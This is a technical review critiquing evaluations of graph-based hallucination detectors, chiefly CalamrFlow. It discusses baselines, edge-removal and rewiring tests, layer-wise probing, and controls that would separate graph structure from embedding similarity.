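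$$C = \min\left(1,\ \max\left(0,\ c + \frac{1}{1+e^{0.5-c}} - 0.5\right)\right)$$

This mostly stretches the cosine similarity $c$, so a $c$ of 0.3 gives a capacity of 0.25 and a $c$ of 0.7 gives 0.75. The capacity is 0 when $c$ is below about 0.10 and 1 when $c$ is above about 0.90. The method keeps an alignment edge only if its capacity is positive, which amounts to a cut-off on cosine similarity. It then lowers the capacity for concepts in poorly matched sentences and sets it to 1 for concepts that share a variable name across the two graphs.

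A maximum-flow algorithm then sends as much flow from one text's graph to the other's as the edges' capacities allow. If an alignment edge has a capacity of 0.9 but the only edge leading to it has a capacity of 0.2, its flow is at most 0.2. The flow therefore depends on the surrounding graph as well as on the edge's own cosine, and edges with little flow count for less.

The classifier is a graph convolutional network with three layers. Each node starts with 771 numbers, of which 768 are the Sentence-BERT embedding of its text and three mark its type, which text it belongs to, and whether it is a concept. In each layer, a node's new vector is a learned transformation of a weighted average of its own vector and its neighbours'. After three layers, a node's vector can include information from nodes up to three edges away. An attention-based pooling step merges the node vectors into one, and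 a small classifier turns that into a score.

Structure and similarity are not independent in CalamrFlow. The grammar of each text shapes the graph, but cosine similarity determines which nodes are aligned across texts and how strongly. Evidence that the network uses alignment edges is therefore also evidence that it uses similarity.

The published formulas also suggest that CalamrFlow may not distinguish who did what to whom. For "The lawyer saved the author", the role part of the verb's embedding is the sum of vectors for the lawyer, the author, the role of saver and the role of saved. "The author saved the lawyer" gives the same sum. A standard graph convolutional network doesn't use edge labels either, so both sentences become a "save" node with the same two neighbours. Any difference would have to come from Sentence-BERT, whose vectors depend on the whole sentence. A test on role-swapped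 sentences would show whether that difference is enough for CalamrFlow to separate them.

### Checking the scores

Landes and colleagues trained a separate model for each of four datasets, held out 15% of each dataset for testing, and averaged the results over five random seeds. The table compares their scores with those of two trivial rules: flagging everything and always guessing the more common label.

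| Dataset | Hallucinated | F1 | F1 if all flagged | Accuracy | Accuracy of commonest label | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 51.5% | 94.8% | 68.0% | 94.9% | 51.5% | 94.9% |
| MedHallu | 49.4% | 89.2% | 66.2% | 89.0% | 50.6% | 89.0% |
| HDM-Bench | 76.0% | 85.0% | 86.3% | 74.6% | 76.0% | 53.4% |
| PubMedQA | 38.7% | 71.0% | 55.8% | 75.6% | 61.3% | 77.5% |

CalamrFlow's accuracy on HaluEval is higher than the 76.8% listed for GPT-3.5-turbo, but CalamrFlow had thousands of labelled HaluEval examples to learn from. Its score is no evidence that it uses structure, because methods without a graph do about as well on other samples of HaluEval: the word counts of Volodichev and colleagues (about 94.5% accuracy), the text classifier of Chundru and Biswas (AUROC 0.977) and perhaps the single cosine that Marín tested (0.941).

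The reported AUROCs seem to come from the detector's yes-or-no verdicts rather than its scores. An AUROC calculated from such verdicts equals the balanced accuracy, and on three of the four datasets the reported AUROC is within half a point of the balanced accuracy that the published recall and accuracy imply. AUROCs calculated from the scores would probably be higher, so accuracy is the fairer basis for comparison with other methods.

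MedHallu provides better evidence because its answers are matched for length. CalamrFlow's F1 on MedHallu is 1.5 points higher than GPT-4o's. But this again compares a trained detector with a general-purpose model, without a cosine or answer-only baseline on the same split.

#### The HDM-Bench result

On HDM-Bench, which pairs source passages with responses, CalamrFlow does slightly worse than flagging every response. Its precision and recall imply that it flags about 96% of them. Landes and colleagues nevertheless report that it improves F1 by 11.4 points over HDM-2, an earlier detector.

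That comparison has two problems. HDM-2's listed F1 of 73.6% is lower than both its precision (74.8%) and its recall (74.4%), which is impossible for a single class, so it is probably an average over both classes. The test data also seem to differ. The figures for GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen in the same table all imply that about 42% of the responses they were tested on were hallucinated, compared with 76% for CalamrFlow. Flagging every response as hallucinated would give an F1 of about 59% on their test data and 86% on CalamrFlow's, so most of the apparent improvement could come from the difference in class balance.

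The PubMedQA result is more encouraging, with accuracy 14 points above that of always predicting the most common label. The dataset's human baseline of 78.0% comes from the original task, which has three labels (yes, no and maybe), so it isn't directly comparable with CalamrFlow's two-label accuracy.

#### How large the test sets were

The paper lists 14,940 test responses for HaluEval but 2,988 in its table of dataset sizes. For all four datasets, the larger number is exactly five times the smaller. Most likely, the smaller number is the size of one test split and the larger is the total over the five runs. This fits HaluEval's size, since its question-answering part has 10,000 questions with two answers each, and a 15% test split of those 20,000 answers would contain 3,000.

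If so, the test sets for HDM-Bench and PubMedQA have only 104 and 124 responses. The five runs may share test responses, so combining them doesn't necessarily give five times the evidence. If 104 and 124 are instead the sizes of the whole datasets, each HDM-Bench test split would have about 16 responses, which is too few to support a conclusion.

### Removing and rewiring edges

Besides plotting distances between aligned nodes layer by layer, Landes and colleagues altered the graphs to test whether the network depends on their edges. They either deleted a fraction of the alignment edges or reconnected them to other nodes, keeping the number of edges the same. They made both changes in a perturbation setting, where they corrupted the graphs at test time, and in an ablation setting, where they reconstructed the graphs in a controlled way.

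At test time, F1 fell steadily as the authors deleted more edges. Rewiring caused a smaller but consistent drop. With reconstructed graphs, F1 went up and down as the changes increased. The paper plots these results as curves without a table of values. The authors conclude that the detector uses graph topology as well as the features of individual nodes.

The test-time drops show that the network's output depends on its edges, but not that the edges help it recognise support. A network trained on intact graphs can fail on damaged ones just because they differ from the training data. Suppose one input feature is 1 for response nodes and 0 for reference nodes, and a layer averages each node with its neighbours. A response node with one response neighbour and two aligned reference nodes gets (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.5. If the two alignment edges are deleted, it gets (1 + 1)/2 = 1. The value doubles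 whether or not those edges linked matching facts, and later layers receive a value that was rare in training.

In this example, rewiring the two edges to different reference nodes leaves the value at 0.5. So unfamiliar averages could also explain why deletion did more harm than rewiring. Rewiring is therefore the more informative test, and the consistent drop in performance it causes is some evidence that the placement of edges matters. But rewiring can still leave some nodes with far more edges than usual and others with none.

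F1 also makes it harder to interpret the drops. If damaged graphs push all scores down by the same amount, F1 can fall a lot while the ranking of responses stays the same. The paper reports precision, recall and accuracy for the altered graphs, but these also depend on the cut-off. AUROC would show whether the ranking got worse.

Deleting edges cannot rule out that CalamrFlow relies on embedding similarity, because it would also hurt a detector that only summed the alignment edge weights.

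The results on reconstructed graphs are harder to interpret. Landes and colleagues suggest that some reconstructed graphs partly compensate for the missing edges. Alternatively, the network may work about equally well with many different sets of edges. The interpretation depends largely on whether the authors retrained the network on the reconstructed graphs, which the paper doesn't state.

### Controls that would separate edges from features

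A better approach is to train a new network for each altered input, so that nothing is unfamiliar at test time. Five comparisons would be particularly useful for CalamrFlow:

| Newly trained model | What it keeps | What equal performance would mean |
|---|---|---|
| No edges | Node features | Edges aren't needed |
| Random edges | Node features and number of edges | Placement of edges isn't needed |
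| Random noise as node features | Edges and their weights | Node text isn't needed once the edges are known |
| Average and lowest alignment weight | A summary of similarity | The GNN adds nothing to similarity |
| Ordinary text-pair classifier | Both texts, without a graph | The graph isn't needed |

*Position* (Bechler-Speicher, Finkelshtein and colleagues, 2025) recommends two such comparisons for every graph benchmark, one with a model that treats the nodes as an unordered set and one with a graph whose edges come only from the similarity of node features. CalamrFlow's alignment edges are already close to these similarity-only edges.

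*Understanding When Graph Convolutional Networks Help* (2025) describes the noise control, which replaces every node's features with random numbers. A model that mainly needs the features should then perform at chance, while one that mainly needs the edges should keep most of its performance. Constant features are a common alternative, but they limit what the network can detect. With identical features, for example, a message-passing network can't distinguish one ring of eight nodes from two rings of four.

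Both versions still reveal how many nodes the response has, and so roughly how long it is. On HaluEval, a network given no text could score well by counting nodes, so these controls should use length-matched data.

None of the five fully separates the arrangement of the alignment edges from their similarity weights. One could do so by swapping endpoints between alignment edges of nearly equal weight, within the same pair of texts, and retraining. The list of weights and the number of edges at each node would stay the same, but the edges would no longer connect the right concepts. If accuracy fell, the network would have been using which concept matches which, not just overall similarity.

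#### Evidence from other graph models

There is good reason to expect some of these controls to do well. Concern about weak evaluation of GNNs dates back to at least 2020. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues credit Errica and colleagues (2020) with a more meaningful evaluation protocol, and cite them for finding that some papers had overstated performance by reporting scores on validation data. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues also note that an edge can be natural without being useful. For example, a citation is a sensible link between two articles, but textual similarity may predict an article's category better.

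*The Impact of Data Characteristics on GNN Evaluation for Detecting Fake News* (2025) compared GNNs with a simple neural network that ignored the graph. On the GossipCop dataset, the simple network was 93.87% accurate and the best GNN was 96.06% accurate, with overlapping confidence intervals. Randomly rewiring the edges also reduced performance only slightly, which suggests that the GNNs relied mostly on node features.

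A GNN can do worse than a model without edges. The survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) gives the example of fraudsters who link their accounts to legitimate ones. Averaging over neighbours then makes the fraudulent accounts look normal. Something similar could happen in CalamrFlow if a wrong concept is aligned with a similar one in the reference, since message passing would mix the two vectors and make them harder to tell apart.

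A network can do worse with random edges than with true ones and still not need edges at all. The clearest example is *GraphPass* (2026), which used GNNs to choose compiler optimisations from a graph of a program's blocks of code. Random edges lowered the accuracy of both networks tested. Removing all edges lowered one network's accuracy by six points but raised the other's to 95.0%, the best result in the paper. The edge-free networks still had some structural information, because a few node features summarised the edges.

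*GraphPass* also shows why the edge-free control has to keep individual nodes. The edge-free network scored 9.7 points higher than a simple network that received only the average of the node features. Someone who compared the full GNN only with the simple network would have attributed this gain to the graph structure, when it came from processing the nodes separately.

Comparing different kinds of GNN doesn't show whether a detector uses the graph's structure. *KG-Guard* (2026) tested five kinds for detecting hallucinations in answers drawn from databases of facts. The best had F1 scores of 82.0 to 87.4 on three datasets, and simpler ones that ignored edge features were only moderately worse. The paper attributes most of the signal to the graph's topology and to markers on the nodes. That may be right, but all five networks used the edges, so the comparison can't separate the effect of topology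 from that of node features.

*Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) has much better controls. It compares a GNN that judges reasoning traces with a length-only baseline, classifiers given only the graph's size and density, a network without message passing, and a GNN in which all edges have the same type. A classifier based on graph statistics did worse than the length-only baseline. Masking "inference" edges lowered accuracy most, to 63.0%, while masking "meta-reflection" edges left it at 67.6%. All the models used the same 11 data splits, so their results can be compared directly.

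For hallucination detection itself, the text-pair control may be the hardest to beat. *FactGraph* (2022) used meaning graphs like CalamrFlow's to check summaries. On its development data, balanced accuracy was 77.7% with graphs alone, 88.4% with text alone and 91.2% with both. Meaning graphs can therefore improve a text classifier, but text was much more useful on its own. CalamrFlow doesn't include this comparison, though fine-tuning a text classifier on the same splits would take little compute.

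### Where the edges come from

The similarity objection applies most strongly to detectors that create edges by thresholding cosine similarity. For each of four detectors, the table gives the source of its edges and the closest available comparison without a graph.

| Detector | What the edges link | Source of edges | With graph | Without graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalamrFlow | Concepts within and across two texts | Grammar and cosine similarity | Accuracy 74.6–94.9% | Not reported |
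| Answer graph | Answers to many questions | Cosine above 0.85 | Recall 0.51 | Recall 0.37 |
| Evidence Graph Consistency | Question, passages and answer sentences | Cosine of at least 0.4 | AUROC 0.556 | AUROC 0.589 |
| CHARM, summaries | Tokens | Attention weights | AUROC 0.754 | AUROC 0.708 |
| CHARM, arithmetic | Tokens | Attention weights | AUROC 0.817 | AUROC 0.806 |

#### Edges between similar answers

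In *Leveraging Graph Structures to Detect Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Nonkes, Agaronian and colleagues (2024) built the answer graph from 11 statements for each of 2,000 biomedical questions: the known correct answer, plus two correct and eight misleading statements written by Llama 2. Each statement became a node. The network received no reference text, so it couldn't directly check whether a statement was supported.

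Their GNN had a recall of 0.51 on test data, averaged over four classes, compared with 0.37 for a simple network that used the same kind of specially trained embeddings. This is weak evidence that the graph structure helped. The simple network reached only 0.43 on its own training data, so it may have been too small or poorly trained. Also, three of the four classes are true statements that differ only in their source, so a model can gain recall by distinguishing Llama 2's wording from a human's.

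The graph also has about 26 million edges for 22,000 statements, or roughly 2,400 neighbours per statement. At most ten of those can be other statements about the same question, so an edge mostly indicates that two sentences resemble each other in some general way. The random split put statements about the same question in both the training and test data, which could help either network.

#### Edges between claims and evidence

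*Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Shen, 2026) used a reference but no GNN. It linked the question, retrieved passages and answer sentences wherever their cosine similarity was at least 0.4. A logistic regression then combined five measures of the graph, such as the share of answer sentences reachable from the question.

On the question-answering part of RAGTruth, the five measures together had an AUROC of 0.556, while coverage alone had 0.589. Coverage is the share of answer sentences with at least one sufficiently similar passage, so it is a simple cosine baseline. Adding graph structure made the detector slightly worse on this data.

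Shen's main conclusion is that the graph score works in opposite directions for different models. Supported answers scored higher than hallucinated ones for three Llama 2 models, but lower for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Mistral. Shen suggests that the GPT models' hallucinations closely follow the wording of the passages. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for a general split is weak. The AUROCs for the Llama models and Mistral were between 0.49 and 0.54, and GPT-4 had only about six hallucinated test answers. Only GPT-3.5 showed a clear reversal, with an AUROC of 0.244 and about 11 hallucinated answers.

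The reversal also depends on the cosine cut-off. At 0.6 or 0.7, supported answers scored higher for all six models. Shen counts this as inconsistent for the GPT models and Mistral because it differs from the pattern at 0.4. It seems more likely that 0.4 is too loose and a stricter cut-off makes the measure work as intended.

Reversing the score for GPT and Mistral raised the pooled AUROC to 0.669, and Shen interprets this as a signal hidden by pooling. But within the two groups, the AUROCs were only 0.524 and 0.509. Reversing one group's scores can move them to the other end of the scale, so that the pooled ranking separates the groups. The Llama models hallucinated far more often, so knowing only whether an answer came from Llama would give an AUROC of about 0.64. Most of the improvement probably comes from this separation between groups.

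#### Edges from attention

Edges can also come from a language model's attention weights. *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection* (Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2025) introduces CHARM, a detector that links two tokens if any attention weight between them exceeds 0.05. The weights become features of the edge. Each node's features are its token's attention to itself and, in some versions, the model's internal vector for the token.

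Frasca and colleagues compared CHARM with a control that CalamrFlow lacks, a version trained and tuned to process the same node features without a graph. Its AUROC was 4.6 points lower for hallucinated tokens in news summaries and 1.1 points lower for arithmetic answers. The 4.6-point gap is convincing because results varied by only about half a point between seeds. The 1.1-point gap is less convincing because results varied by up to 0.7 points over three seeds.

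But removing the graph also removed all the attention weights between different tokens, so the gap could come from the weights themselves rather than from message passing over them. Lookback Lens is a logistic regression on the share of each token's attention that goes to the prompt rather than to the response so far. On the news summaries it reached 0.744, a point below CHARM, so a simple summary of the attention weights recovers most of the difference between CHARM with and without its graph. The fairest control would add such summaries to each node's features and retrain the edge-free version.

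Some detectors combine attention with similarity, so researchers can remove the similarity and keep the edges. *Detecting Hallucinations for Large Language Model-based Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2026) reports this test for LUCID, which detects hallucinations in answers based on databases of linked facts. LUCID's edges carry attention scores and the semantic similarity between each relation and the question. Removing the similarity scores lowered performance moderately. LUCID therefore doesn't depend on those scores alone, though its attention scores might also reflect similarity.

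The word "graph" in a detector's description can also refer only to its input. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment*, Li, Han and colleagues (2025) give a language model facts from a graph, written out as text. Their detector measures how much attention goes to the facts on the shortest path between the question and the correct answer, and averages each answer token's highest cosine similarity with a set of relevant facts. Computing these measures requires knowing the correct answer in advance. The detector also uses surface features such as punctuation counts, but no message passing.

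## Measuring similarity layer by layer

Examining a trained detector layer by layer takes less work than retraining it on altered graphs. A graph detector such as CalamrFlow computes a new vector for every concept at each layer. Researchers can measure the distance between each response concept and its aligned reference concept, both at the input and after each layer, and compare these distances between supported and hallucinated responses. If the distances are similar for both classes at the input but differ in later layers, the detector seems to be computing something that input similarity doesn't contain.

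### CalamrFlow's distance plots

Landes and colleagues ran this test on CalamrFlow. They plotted the mean cosine distance between aligned nodes against the alignment flow for supported and hallucinated responses. The two classes had similar mean distances at the input, but the separation between them changed across the GNN's layers. They conclude that the model "does not simply threshold input-level embedding similarity".

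The evidence for this is a set of plots. The paper fits no cosine baseline to the input distances and reports no effect size, meaning the difference between the class means divided by the typical spread within a class. A gap on a plot can mislead because distances may spread out more in some layers than in others. Suppose the two classes have mean distances of 0.30 and 0.32 at the input, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and 0.50 and 0.60 after the last layer, with a standard deviation of 0.20. The gap grows fivefold, but if the distances are normally distributed, the AUROC of a single cut-off falls from 0.76 to 0.64.

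### Equal means, different distributions

Even if the means were exactly equal at the input, the distances could still separate the classes. Suppose the similarities of supported responses are normally distributed with a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and those of hallucinated responses have the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.15. This could happen with a mix of off-topic responses and near-copies of the reference. A single cut-off then has an AUROC of 0.50. But if the score is how far the similarity lies from 0.70, in either direction, the AUROC is

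$$\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\frac{0.15}{0.05} \approx 0.795$$

Flagging every response with a similarity outside 0.62 to 0.78 would catch 59% of the hallucinated responses and wrongly flag 11% of the supported ones. A neural network can easily learn this rule, which uses only similarity.

Averaging over nodes can also hide a single bad match. If nine aligned concepts each have a distance of 0.05 and a tenth has 0.55, the mean is 0.10, the same as for ten concepts at 0.10 each. CalamrFlow's attention-based pooling can weight nodes differently, so it could learn to give the bad match more weight.

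An average over aligned pairs may leave out the response concepts that have no match in the reference, which are the most suspicious ones. If CalamrFlow cubes the cosine similarities, for example, a pair with a cosine of 0.45 falls below its cut-off and gets no alignment edge. The network can still detect unmatched concepts because they have no alignment edges. The flow values, which the method calculates from cosine similarities, could also differ between the classes at the input even if the mean distances don't.

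### Why distances change in later layers

Training a classifier pushes its internal vectors apart by class, whatever cue it uses. A network that only counted the nodes in a response would have to give short and long responses different vectors, and their distances to the reference would probably change too. Another plot in the paper shows the third-layer vectors in three dimensions, with supported and hallucinated examples in separate regions. For the same reason, any network that classifies its examples well should produce a plot like that.

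Some of the change doesn't need training. *A Survey on Oversmoothing in Graph Neural Networks* (Rusch, Bronstein and Mishra, 2023) describes how node vectors tend to grow more alike as a GNN gets deeper, because each layer mixes neighbouring vectors. How fast this happens depends on the graph.

Suppose an aligned response node and reference node have vectors at right angles, so their cosine distance is 1. The reference node also has three neighbours in its own text, each with the same vector as itself. A layer with no learned weights replaces each node's vector with the average of its own and its neighbours' vectors. If the response is a single node, the distance drops to 0.14. If the response node also has three neighbours with the same vector as itself, the distance drops only to 0.53. This gap comes entirely from the difference in response size, so an untrained network could also show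 a separation on HaluEval, where length differs so much between the classes.

*Not too little, not too much* (2022) proves that, in a model of random graphs, plain averaging over neighbours first draws nodes with the same label together, which improves prediction. Further averaging eventually collapses all the nodes to a single point.

CalamrFlow's result counts against one version of the similarity objection, that the detector applies a single cut-off to the mean aligned distance. If that mean barely differs between the classes, no such cut-off could reach CalamrFlow's 94.9% accuracy on HaluEval. But the detector could still be using the largest distance, the spread of the distances or the number of unmatched concepts.

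### Probes at every layer

A stronger version of the test would train a probe at every layer, including the input, to predict whether a response is hallucinated. The probes need equal capacity, or a later layer could score higher only because its probe is more powerful. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) follows this design for language models, training a linear probe and a small fixed-size neural network on each layer's output and on the embeddings that enter the first layer.

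For CalamrFlow, each probe could receive the mean, maximum and spread of the aligned distances at its layer. If the input probe did as well as the last one, the learned layers would add nothing to these three numbers. A second set of probes could use the node vectors, averaged over the response and reduced to a common size, since they have 771 numbers at the input and 256 later. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a random projection to 64 numbers at each layer to measure how much information survives compression. It also trains a probe on short character sequences from the text to measure how much the wording reveals without the model.

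An untrained copy of the detector, with random weights and the same graphs, would show how much separation comes from message passing alone, though it may blur the classes more than a trained one would. *Oversmoothing, Oversquashing, Heterophily, Long-Range, and more* (2025) notes that many reports of node vectors collapsing come from untrained networks, while networks that learn can keep informative differences. According to *Position: Don't be Afraid of Over-Smoothing And Over-Squashing* (2026), a suitable measure of smoothing depends on how the network passes messages, so it would be sensible to report other measures alongside cosine distance.

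#### Random-label controls

A probe can also score well by learning the task itself from incidental features of the vectors. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to predict parts of speech from the vectors of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the labels are random, a probe can learn them only by memorising each word's label. Their measure, selectivity, is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the random one.

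| Vectors | Linear probe: accuracy | Linear probe: selectivity | Neural probe: accuracy | Neural probe: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3% | 20.6 | 97.1% | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 26.0 | 97.3% | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 31.4 | 97.0% | 8.8 |

Probes on the first layer are slightly more accurate than probes on the second, which are no more accurate than probes on an untrained network. The selectivities suggest that this is because word identity, which a probe can use to guess the part of speech, is easier to recover from the first layer and the untrained network. Comparing probe accuracy across a detector's layers could mislead in the same way if input similarity is easier to recover from some layers than from others.

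Selectivity has its own problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random task is unlike real language because it always gives a word such as "love" the same label, even though "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the random task fell substantially when the vectors came from a randomly initialised model, so this accuracy depends on the vectors as well as on the probe's capacity to memorise.

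Random labels for words can't be applied directly to hallucination detection, where most responses appear only once. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a version that is easier to adapt. Its probes could score well from a hidden state's position alone, because some positions have higher success rates. The control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so each position keeps its success rate but the individual labels become random. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other.

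To test the similarity objection, one could train a control probe on labels shuffled among responses with nearly the same cosine similarity to the reference. Suppose half the responses have low similarity and 80% of them are hallucinated, while 20% of the high-similarity half are. After shuffling within each half, a control probe that distinguishes only the two halves gets an AUROC of 0.80. Only a higher score, such as 0.95, would suggest that a probe trained on the real labels uses more than similarity. But with many inputs and few examples, the control probe may fit noise in the shuffled labels and score below 0.80, which would exaggerate the difference. A simple model given only the similarity would reveal this problem by scoring higher than the control probe.

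### Removing similarity before probing

Researchers can also try to erase similarity from a layer's vectors and then train a new probe on what is left. If the new probe still detects hallucinations, the layer contains information about hallucinations beyond the erased similarity.

Training a probe to predict similarity and removing its direction from every vector can leave the similarity information in place. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows why. In small networks trained to track brackets and parity, a new probe trained after the removal had the same accuracy as the original (1.000 in one case) or almost the same (0.988 after 0.987 in another). If a vector contains the same value twice, as in $(y, y)$, a probe may use only the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves $(0, y)$, and a new probe can use the second.

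In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) report that removing one direction reduced hallucination detection to chance in three language models. This seems to contradict the previous result, but the two are compatible because Lee and colleagues removed the difference between the class means. A probe's own direction is usually different, because training also takes account of correlations between dimensions. Removing the difference between the means leaves both classes with the same mean in every dimension, so a logistic regression fitted to the data can do no better than a constant guess. For a linear probe, the drop to chance therefore follows from the algebra and would happen on any dataset. A drop to chance in a nonlinear detector would be more informative.

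The same algebra gives a better way to remove similarity. For vectors $h_i$ with similarities $c_i$, compute

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i-\bar{c})(h_i-\bar{h}), \qquad h_i' = h_i - \frac{h_i\cdot v}{\|v\|^2}\,v$$

No dimension of the new vectors $h_i'$ correlates with similarity, so a linear regression on the same data cannot predict similarity from them. On new data, the removal is only approximate.

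This still leaves nonlinear functions of similarity in the layer. In the equal-means example, a layer might contain both the similarity $c$ and its distance from 0.70. The two are uncorrelated, so removing $v$ deletes $c$ but leaves the distance, and a new probe could still reach an AUROC of 0.795 from similarity alone. Researchers would therefore have to remove several quantities, such as the mean, the minimum, the spread and the distance from the average.

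Jiang's remedy is to repeatedly train a probe and remove its direction until no linear probe beats chance, then compare the damage with that from removing the same number of random directions. The comparison is essential because removing many directions does damage whichever ones are chosen. In a transformer trained on brackets, removing 32 of 128 directions this way eliminated 83% of the above-chance accuracy, while removing 32 random directions eliminated 4%. Removing 100 random directions eliminated 59%. CalamrFlow's layers are only 256 numbers wide, so a long series of removals could damage them in the same way.

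If a probe still detects hallucinations after similarity has been thoroughly removed from a layer, that is good evidence that the layer contains more than similarity. Failure is harder to interpret because similarity is partly a proxy for support, so removing it may also remove some of the genuine signal.

The layer with the most accurate probe also isn't necessarily the one that matters most to the network. In one pretrained model that Jiang tested, probes were most accurate at layer 11, but removing a direction did the most harm at layer 7. So a plot showing the classes furthest apart in CalamrFlow's last layer wouldn't establish that the detector makes its decision there.

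### Closeness to a "ground truth" embedding

Layer-by-layer distances can also serve as the detector itself. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Mir (2025) averages GPT-2's hidden states for a statement at each layer. Two small trained networks map this average and an embedding from the encoder MiniLM into a shared space, where the cosine between them is the layer's "alignment" with the truth. In a test on 500 statements, the final layer's alignment averaged 0.89 for factual statements and −0.30 for hallucinated ones.

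However, the method's formal definition computes the "ground truth" embedding from the response itself, without a reference, so the alignment compares two models' vectors for the same text. This is consistent with Mir's description of the method as needing no external source. If the embedding came from a correct answer, the method would need that answer at test time.

Training also optimizes directly for the gap between the classes. The loss is $(1-s)^2$ for a factual statement and $\max(0, s+\delta)^2$ for a hallucinated one, where $s$ is the cosine. It is zero when factual statements reach 1 and hallucinated ones fall to $-\delta$ or lower. The paper gives $\delta$ as 0.3 in one place and 0.2 in another, so successful training would produce an average of about −0.30 for hallucinated statements. The loss doesn't directly target the speed at which the vectors change from layer to layer, and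 that speed is the same for both classes (0.22).

The mapping networks could even produce this gap without GPT-2. If one network always returned the same vector, the other could map MiniLM embeddings of factual-looking text to that vector and everything else to its opposite. The alignment would then be 1 or −1 at every layer.

The layer-by-layer results point in that direction. Mir reports 13 layers but GPT-2 has 12, so the first is presumably the embeddings of the individual words. The effect size there is already 2.45, which for bell-shaped distributions gives an AUROC of 0.96, matching the full method's 0.959. If that first layer is the word embeddings, GPT-2's later processing adds little that the method needs.

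The reported numbers are too inconsistent to be sure. An effect size of 2.83 for the final layer implies an AUROC of about 0.98, but a version of the detector that uses only that layer scores 0.846. A plot of alignment by layer shows factual statements at about −0.15 and hallucinated ones at −0.20, but the tables give averages over layers of 0.72 and −0.24. Overfitting may explain part of this. Mir trained on 800 of 1,000 examples, so if the 500 test statements came from the same set, at least 300 of them were training data. Balanced accuracy on validation data was only about 0.73.

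Two controls would resolve most of this. The first replaces GPT-2's hidden states with a constant vector before retraining, and the second shuffles the training labels. Both need scores on statements outside the mapping networks' training data.

Averages can also mislead researchers choosing which layers to use. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) selects layers by the cosine between the mean factual vector and the mean hallucinated vector, and treats a low cosine as a sign that the layer is informative. But if the two means are (10, 0.5) and (10, −0.5), their cosine is 0.995 even though the second coordinate could separate the classes perfectly.

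### How much wording a detector retains

*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* measures how much surface information reaches a detector's final decision stage. It compares detectors that use a language model's hidden state at one layer with a detector that uses the changes from each layer to the next. The reasoning is that information about wording stays fairly constant across layers, so subtracting one layer's state from the next should cancel much of it.

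To measure how much wording remains, the researchers trained a regression to predict a compressed summary of the answer's words from the vectors that each detector's decision stage receives. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in that summary that the regression predicts on held-out answers. They also checked whether answers with similar vectors have similar wording, using a ratio that equals 1 when their wording is no more similar than that of random pairs. The table gives both measures for the science questions of ARC-Challenge, along with how often each detector picked the correct answer from the options.

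| Input to the decision stage | $R^2$ for wording | Wording ratio | Correct answer chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state, averaged over the answer | 0.191 | 3.13 | 67.7% |
| Hidden state, last token | 0.086 | 2.26 | 68.6% |
| Layer-to-layer changes | 0.007 | 1.01 | 62.2% |

In the study's interpretation, this is a trade-off. The hidden state contains information about correctness that the changes lack, but it also reveals more of the wording. A detector could use the wording as a shortcut that would help on the training benchmark and fail elsewhere. The hidden-state probe's lead shrinks to 0.9 points on other reasoning benchmarks, which is consistent with this interpretation. The study's own detector adds restricted information about the hidden state to the changes. It reaches 74.2% on ARC-Challenge, and no part of it has an $R^2$ above 0.009.

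The trade-off seen on ARC-Challenge only partly holds across benchmarks. When each detector was trained and tested on the same benchmark, the hidden-state probe won on two of six benchmarks and the layer-to-layer detector on four. The layer-to-layer detector's advantage in transfer was more consistent, with better results on other benchmarks in five of the six cases.

It is also unclear whether subtraction removes the wording. The 0.007 comes from 256 numbers that a trained network extracts from the raw changes, while the hidden states are 4,096 unprocessed numbers. A network trained to predict correctness and compress its input into 256 numbers would probably discard most of the wording anyway. The raw changes should retain a lot of it, because they add up to the last hidden state minus the first. A fairer comparison would train the same network on the hidden states. *PARALLAX* (2026) includes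 a control of this kind, a version of its detector that uses the same three layers but not the differences between them.

The researchers also retrained their detector with hidden states from six layers in the early, middle or late third of the network and tested each version on eight reasoning benchmarks. Average accuracy was 63.7% with early layers, 75.6% with middle layers and 69.5% with late layers, compared with 63.1% without any hidden states. The early layers, which mostly reflect surface form, added almost nothing. All three versions were the same size, and seven of the eight benchmarks played no part in training. This comparison is much better evidence than a plot of distances, and it suggests that a detector needs more than surface wording, although the study has no embedding-similarity baseline.

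The same measurement could test the similarity objection directly, with cosine similarity to the reference in place of wording. For CalamrFlow, a regression would predict the cosine from the 256 numbers that its final classifier receives. If the detector's score were a strictly decreasing function of that cosine, a flexible enough regression could recover the cosine almost perfectly, so poor recovery by such a regression would rule this out. Good recovery would show only that the cosine is available to the classifier, which would probably also be true in a detector that really checks support.

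## Measuring what a detector adds to similarity

Researchers often answer the similarity objection by reporting AUROCs for the detector and a cosine baseline. The gap between these AUROCs is easy to misread because it doesn't show how much information the detector's score shares with cosine similarity.

A detector can beat the baseline without checking any claims. If the baseline uses a weak encoder and the detector has in effect learned a better one, the detector will score higher because it measures similarity more precisely. A detector can also lose to the baseline and still be useful. For example, a detector that only compares names and numbers with the reference would pass the off-topic response "Many seabirds nest on cliffs in spring", which contains neither. It could do badly on a test set full of such responses but might catch many of the one-fact errors that cosine similarity misses.

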